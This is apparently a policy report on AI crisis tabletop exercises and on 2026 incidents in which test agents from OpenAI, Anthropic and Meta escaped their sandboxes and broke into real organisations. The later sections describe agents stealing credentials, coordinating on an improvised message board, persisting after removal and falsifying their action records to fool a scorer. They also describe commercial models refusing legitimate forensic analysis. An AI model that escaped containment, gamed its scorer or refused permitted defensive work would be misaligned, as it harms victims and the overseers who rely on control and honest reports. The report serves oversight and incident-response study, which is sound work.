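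Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former American officials, and 11 of those were in the same group. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. In one group of 12, nine were junior analysts and only one had worked in government. RAND wanted a broad range of players, which is sensible if the aim is to collect ideas. But with this mix of players, the results are a better guide to what well-informed people worry about than to how a real cabinet would behave.

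### Deciding whether it is a crisis

A second set of exercises used a crisis with a less obvious beginning. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on one session each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed the exercises with Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. In each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of a cabinet.

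The scenario involved misuse rather than loss of control. Criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model from a government-backed developer, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second round, a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards. The government had some influence over FlowGPT's developer, but that didn't help with a model anyone could run.

The officials in the European exercise spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it, because nobody had agreed beforehand when a wave of AI-enabled attacks becomes a national crisis. The American players did not have this problem, presumably because their scenario opened with 26 deaths. A real incident that built up gradually would be more like the European scenario. Such a delay is a problem for laws like the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, which would require an official to determine that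 an incident has occurred before ordering a shutdown.

The officials also could not reliably evaluate the model themselves, so they depended on what its developer chose to tell them about the risks. They had no baseline assessment of how exposed their critical infrastructure was, which made it hard to decide what to protect first. The American players had similar trouble. They wanted the government to be able to analyse an unfamiliar AI system quickly, but noted that AI companies employ most of the people who could do this.

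The European scenario added a conflict of interest. The state had publicly funded FlowGPT's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a failure and damaging a national asset. Written emergency plans rarely deal with this kind of reluctance, but a discussion among people playing ministers is a fairly good way to reveal it.

In the European games, international negotiations could not keep up with the crisis. Officials had to decide whether to share intelligence about the attacks only with trusted allies or more widely, possibly even with adversaries. All the American groups wanted to prepare diplomatic channels in advance, including a private one to China. The two sets of results are not fully independent, since both came from exercises using RAND's method, but the players came from four countries and faced quite different crises.

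### Exercises with little published detail

RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run "hundreds" of simulations, far more than the four behind the Robot Insurgency report. RAND's other reports in the series include *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) and *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026). Players in Viral Uplift, a scenario about a biological crisis, wanted better monitoring of how dangerous capabilities spread and earlier warning of outbreaks. Girven, a RAND researcher, says RAND plans to combine the findings from different scenarios. This would help separate recurring problems from those specific to one scenario.

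The American cybersecurity agency CISA held its first AI exercise with companies in June 2024. Microsoft hosted it at its offices in Reston, Virginia, and OpenAI and Nvidia also took part, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise* reports that participants spent four hours on a simulated cyberattack involving an AI-enabled system and looked for ways to share information and work together. Participants told Axios that an attack on such a system would need a different playbook from an ordinary hack. The exercise was useful preparation for an attack on an AI company, but it did not rehearse stopping the company's own model.

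Canada's government held a full-day exercise in spring 2025 with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. The participants came from government, universities and business. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* recommends that governments start work immediately on the most challenging scenarios but describes its findings as preliminary.

In October 2026 Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said that G7 finance ministers had approved tabletop exercises on AI-driven cyberattacks. Colliander's *AI-attacker mot banker ökar* (2026) reports that the authorities will use the results to test their routines and revise their crisis manuals, and that private banks may take part in some scenarios. Officials had not announced a date, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026). The G7's cyber experts had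 already completed an exercise in cross-border coordination for the financial sector on 18 May, according to the Bank of Canada's *G7 2026 Cross-Border Coordination Exercise (CBCE)* (2026).

Revising the manuals is the most promising part of the G7 plan, because finding a gap in an exercise helps only once somebody closes it. If the ministries ran the same scenario again a year later with different players, they could see whether the new manuals helped.

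### What AI companies rehearse

Curi reported in October 2026 that senior executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies have been working through scenarios for the public and political revolt that might follow a catastrophe. They think the most likely event is a cyberattack that cuts people off from financial services, the internet, or even power and water. The cause might be a swarm of AI agents escaping from a company's test environment, or a person misusing a public model. Many industry insiders told Axios they expected a major event within six to twelve months.

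The planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, because the executives want to influence the laws that American leaders will turn to after a first disaster. They assume that Democrats would move fast to shut down AI.

Little else is public. Curi does not report who takes part, what the scripts contain or what the companies have changed as a result. OpenAI said that its teams "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios" and that it does not treat these as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

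OpenAI's description is broad enough to include technical emergencies, so the companies may rehearse more than public relations. But preparing to brief Congress is no evidence that a company can contain a model. Companies could publish more about their exercises without helping a model evade containment. For example, they could give the date of each exercise, the participants' jobs, the time from the first alarm to a decision, and the number of faults found and later fixed.

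### How much an exercise can prove

A bad result in an exercise is more informative than a good one. If a dozen experienced people cannot work out who has the authority to isolate a data centre, the plan very probably has a gap, or at least people's knowledge of it does. If everything goes smoothly, the scenario may have been too easy.

Inspection is sometimes a better way to find gaps than an exercise, because an inspector can find a missing plan without bringing people together for a game. Sweden's financial regulator examined 50 banks, insurers and other financial companies and found weaknesses in their crisis and recovery plans, according to Colliander. An exercise is more useful when a plan exists but two people each think the other is in charge.

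RAND's format also provides very little evidence about how quickly people would respond. A week passes in the game between the first round and the second, however long the players take to agree. Everyone is awake, in the same room and already thinking about AI. The company in the invented case of the coding agent had seven hours, starting in the middle of the night. The organisers would have to run the exercise in real time and start it without warning to find out whether the company could meet that deadline.

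The players also know that their decisions will harm nobody. An official might recommend cutting off a region's networks in a game but hesitate when real hospitals depend on them. Robot Insurgency's players did ask about the economic and social effects of the emergency measures they wanted, but their choices are probably still a poor guide to how much certainty they would demand before giving a real order.

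An exercise's script can influence the results as much as the players do. AI 2027, a detailed scenario of a rapid takeoff, shows how widely scripts can vary. Its writers wrote it one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again. Afterwards they wrote a more hopeful branch from roughly the same premises. Players who see only one branch may prepare for the wrong emergency, so organisers should vary how quickly the crisis develops, whether the AI resists and whether its developer cooperates.

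RAND has suggested a follow-up to Robot Insurgency in which players might be able to analyse and attribute the attack quickly. This could be closer to an experiment if RAND gave the ability to four groups chosen at random, withheld it from four others, and checked which groups recommended a response that suited the true culprit. If four of the eight did, and the ability made no difference, the chance that those four were exactly the groups that had it would be 1 in 70. The trial would take 16 hours of play and about 100 people, which is not much for an organisation that has already run hundreds of games. It would test whether fast attribution leads to better decisions, but not whether anyone can build a tool that provides it.

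## The incidents of 2026 as a test of detection and response

The players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise struggled because they didn't know who was behind an attack. Hugging Face had the same problem in July 2026, when AI agents broke into its systems and it could not tell whose they were. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could attack software. They had got out of a test environment that should have had no internet access.

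The incident helped prompt the AI Kill Switch Act and the European inquiry, and it provides the best measurement so far of how quickly companies detect and stop misbehaving agents. That speed is becoming more important because, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments.

### The timeline

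Most of these dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its accompanying technical report. The times of the first and last known actions against Hugging Face come from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of Hugging Face's own technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in a training run reach the internet without permission, and an OpenAI team notices at around this time |
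| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff trace it to an ExploitGym test and decide not to stop the test |
| 4 to 7 July | The agents' activity crashes an internal system; OpenAI finds signs of a break-in, rebuilds the system and resumes testing |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 9 July | The campaign that leads to Hugging Face begins |
| 11 July | Agents steal passwords and keys from Hugging Face and start running commands on its servers |
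| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts the agents off |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an unknown AI system attacked it |
| 19 July | OpenAI receives another alert and starts shutting down the test |
| 20 July | The two companies realise that they are investigating the same incident |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly names its own models |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its findings |

OpenAI let three outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigate the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

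The damage was limited. The agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and copied some of the company's private source code. But the only customer content they opened was a set of answers to cybersecurity challenges, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*.

### When OpenAI noticed

In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". Four days later, Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the investigation, that OpenAI had noticed the activity only well after Hugging Face had contained the attack and someone had alerted the FBI. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* adds that OpenAI complained of several inaccuracies in the Reuters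 report but didn't respond when asked what they were.

OpenAI gave more detail in August at Black Hat, a security conference. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) summarises the talk. OpenAI had found some stolen passwords in its own investigation, and on 20 July it asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already done so because the attacker had used them, and that was how OpenAI learned that its agents were the attacker. The report of 26 August added the sightings in May and June.

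These accounts are mostly consistent because they describe different discoveries. OpenAI knew in late May that some agents were breaking the rules, by 5 July that someone had broken into one of its own systems, and on 20 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The statement of 21 July was accurate but left out the important fact that the alert of 19 July came from a separate attack by the agents on OpenAI itself. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone after 13 July, that alert would not have gone off. Hugging Face might still have identified the culprit, since its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence.

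The accounts also differ on when the companies first spoke. OpenAI says it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer worried about its own data. *Reuters*, as cited by Security Affairs, gives the date as about 20 July. Reuters' sources may not have counted a routine customer enquiry as first contact.

### How long each step took

| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| From the first unauthorised internet access to the shutdown of the test | 54 days |
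| From the 27 June alert to the shutdown of the test | 22 days |
| From the first theft of Hugging Face's passwords to the cut-off | 58 hours |
| From the cut-off to OpenAI's alert of 19 July | Almost 6 days |
| From the first theft to the identification of OpenAI's agents | 9 days |
| From the 19 July alert to the start of the shutdown | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| From the 19 July alert to the shutdown of the last known version in the main model's family | 10 days |

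Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions that the agents took over four and a half days, an average of one every 22 seconds. On 11 July, the busiest day, there was one every 11 seconds. Most of these actions failed, but Willison reports that the agents went from running code in one place to controlling several groups of Hugging Face's servers in under 13 hours. The response took 58 hours, which was far too slow to prevent this.

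People could not have followed the agents' conversation in real time either. Someone who spent ten seconds on each of the 70,000 messages and files would need almost five 40-hour weeks.

OpenAI's response on 19 July took about as long as the response in the invented coding agent case. The alert came just after 5 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. Less than three hours later, while staff were still investigating, the agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. One agent also created an administrator account, which responders took eight hours to delete.

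All three alerts that OpenAI describes, on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, fell on a weekend, as did most of the attack on Hugging Face. That may be a coincidence, but a company that practises its emergency plan only on weekdays is not preparing for weekend incidents, which are harder to handle.

Nobody outside OpenAI has fully checked its response times. The company hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate its key findings, but OpenAI's agreement with the independent investigators excluded the company's response.

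### Warnings that led to nothing

OpenAI had four chances to stop the agents, after the sighting in May and after each of the three alerts, but only the last alert led it to shut the test down for good. Detection worked fairly well, but acting on it was the weak step in the chain of probabilities, as in the Megaspeed smuggling case.

On 27 June the staff on duty worked out that agents were using an internal system as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network. They still advised that the test could continue, although stopping it would have done little more than delay some research.

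OpenAI responded on 5 July but treated the problem mainly as a security flaw. Staff took the damaged system offline, cancelled passwords and blocked the route the agents had used. The leaders of the response didn't know about the message board or understand why it was important. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet within about a day. They had a new message board by that afternoon.

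Acting in May might not have prevented the attack. The agents the team saw then were in a different training run, so stopping that run would not have stopped the July test. But the model that did most of the damage trained while the message board and internet access were available, and OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for using methods like these. An investigation in May could therefore have changed what the model learned.

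The incident also shows why cleaning up is separate from containment. On 13 July agents stole a key that let them create administrator passwords. Six days later, agents running a different OpenAI model found the leftover material and used it to make themselves administrators again. The copies OpenAI had to shut down were on its own computers, and nobody was trying to hide them. Yet even after OpenAI understood what had happened, it took until 23 July to report that it had shut down all work involving the main model's family, and on 29 July it found and shut down another version.

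### Who stopped the attack

Hugging Face did, without knowing whose agents they were. It could close its own systems to them, but it couldn't switch them off because they were running at OpenAI. OpenAI could have switched them off at any time but didn't know it needed to.

Hugging Face may also have had some luck. Wijk and colleagues found that a large share of the agents stopped early on 12 July, but could not establish why. Recorded actions that day fell to about half the previous day's number, although Hugging Face did not cut off access until the 13th. Without the cut-off, the attack might have continued at a lower level or died out.

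Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company discovered the attack through a language model that sorts its security data and looks for connections between weak signals. But the system didn't mark the alert as critical, so it didn't immediately page the people on call, and Hugging Face lost time. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week.

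Ordinary precautions also limited the damage. The agents twice tried to enter Hugging Face's main production database and failed, because it accepted connections only from approved addresses.

Safeguards in commercial AI models made the investigation harder. Hugging Face wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the commercial models it tried first refused much of the work because their safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies these models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

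Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own servers. This also kept the stolen passwords in the logs from leaving Hugging Face. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Hugging Face now advises others to choose and test such a model before they need it.

These widely discussed refusals probably didn't prolong the attack by much. Hugging Face says they hindered analysis of the logs, whereas the delay in stopping the agents came from the alert that nobody received in time. The logs were also difficult to analyse because the agents had encoded much of what they stole, and a simple search found only a quarter of the exposed secrets. The agents also left behind test code that looked just like real malware. According to SANS, a security training organisation, Hugging Face therefore rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure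 from clean copies.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's new rules cover both detection and the decision to act. The company is writing down which behaviour staff must report, which teams must respond, who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. It now requires automatic monitoring of its most capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or tests. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

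The new rule reverses the burden of proof. The alert of 27 June was genuine and the staff knew it, so under this rule they could not have dismissed it as false. But the rule applies only to the most severe alerts, so a person or system must first judge severity, and Hugging Face's system got that step wrong.

Under the new rules, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity is discovered, and staff then have 30 minutes to check it. At the pace of 11 July, agents would take about 320 actions in that hour, a big improvement on the almost 1,800 they would take in five and a half hours. OpenAI is working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers the alert, and eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe problems.

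OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The page would have prevented the break-in if staff had responded as quickly as they did on 19 July, but would have made no difference if they had responded as they did on 27 June. OpenAI's estimate is probably optimistic, because it improved the monitoring using what it had learned from this incident, and the next one may look different.

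### The cases at Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the contractor that provided the test environment, had left them connected.

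| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in began | 11 July | April, in the earliest cases | Not published |
| Company learned that its model was responsible | 20 July | 23 to 24 July | Not published |
| Time between the two | 9 days | About 12 to 16 weeks | Unknown |
| Company began telling the victims | 20 July | 27 July | Not published |
| Public statement | 21 July | 30 July | 6 August |

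Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it began looking for incidents, and had identified all three by the next day. Detection was therefore slow mostly because nobody had looked. Anthropic acknowledges that monitoring the tests as they ran would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything.

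The fastest response in any of these cases was automatic. A Claude model published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library of code, and PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour. By then 15 real systems had downloaded and run it, including one at a security company whose passwords the model obtained. In another case the model identified its target as real and stopped by itself, but an older model kept attacking after doing the same.

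Meta has published much less. It said in a statement, quoted in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026), that a "misconfiguration" during testing by Irregular had given a model internet access, and that the model had then exploited a weakness in another company's service. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and cites a person who said the model had changed the victim's internal systems. Without dates, the case provides no evidence on response times.

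### How mild the conditions were

Wijk and colleagues found that OpenAI's agents already knew how to produce the answers to their tasks. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they thought it would detect their cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check. Some agents refused to take part. A Hugging Face employee told Forlini that whenever the agents sent a destructive command to the company's cloud systems, they only simulated running it.

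The agents made some effort to keep their access, setting up programs that came back after someone deleted them and finding new routes when old ones closed. But they depended on OpenAI's computers throughout, so OpenAI could stop them by ending the test. A model trying to survive would have had a strong reason to copy itself elsewhere. Almost six days passed between Hugging Face's cut-off and OpenAI's next alert, while the model in the invented case needed only twelve hours to get beyond reach.

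Agents that tried to hide from people would also have been harder to detect. These agents discussed their plans openly in their written reasoning, and OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers. They did try to deceive the scorer by falsifying the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it saw changed the logs its monitors use.

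The incident was also mild because everyone cooperated once they knew what was happening. OpenAI shut down its own model and shared evidence with Hugging Face. If the agents had belonged to a criminal group or a hostile government, Hugging Face could not have relied on their operator to do either.

The companies had removed some of their normal safeguards to measure what the models could do. OpenAI later found that using ChatGPT's software and instructions could reduce its models' tendency to attack computer systems during the test more than 100-fold. The incidents therefore probably make such behavior look more common than it would be in public products. They provide less evidence about how quickly a company would respond if a public product did behave this way.

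The published cases are not a representative sample. Anthropic looked for incidents because OpenAI had disclosed one, and the Anthropic and Meta incidents both happened in tests run with the same contractor. Incidents that take a long time to detect are the most likely to be missing, so typical detection times are probably longer than the published ones. In a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. Finding out whether there have been other incidents would take fairly little work. Anthropic needed two days to find three incidents in records it already had, and any developer that keeps its test logs could do the same.
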